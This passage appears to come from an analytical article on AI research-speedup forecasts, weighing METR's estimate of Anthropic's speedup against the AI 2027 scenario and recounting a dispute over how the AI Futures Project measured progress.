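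The simple extrapolations don't depend on the model in the same way, but they share much of their evidence. Several rely on Anthropic's data about itself, and the slowest uses staff reports of their own productivity, a kind of evidence that METR considered very weak. If Anthropic's speedup were 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, and AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24-fold, close to what Lifland and colleagues assumed for May. If the acceleration instead reflects Anthropic scaling up RL later than OpenAI, AI's share would be even smaller.

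An earlier dispute shows how much such grades can depend on the choice of measure. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, while the speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply, apparently from one of the forecasters, pointed out that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. By November, the research speedup, which had been furthest behind, was five months ahead of the scenario. Research may have sped up that much in a few months, but the earlier figure was the AI Futures Project's own estimate and the later one came from METR's study of a single company, so some of the jump could come from the change in method.
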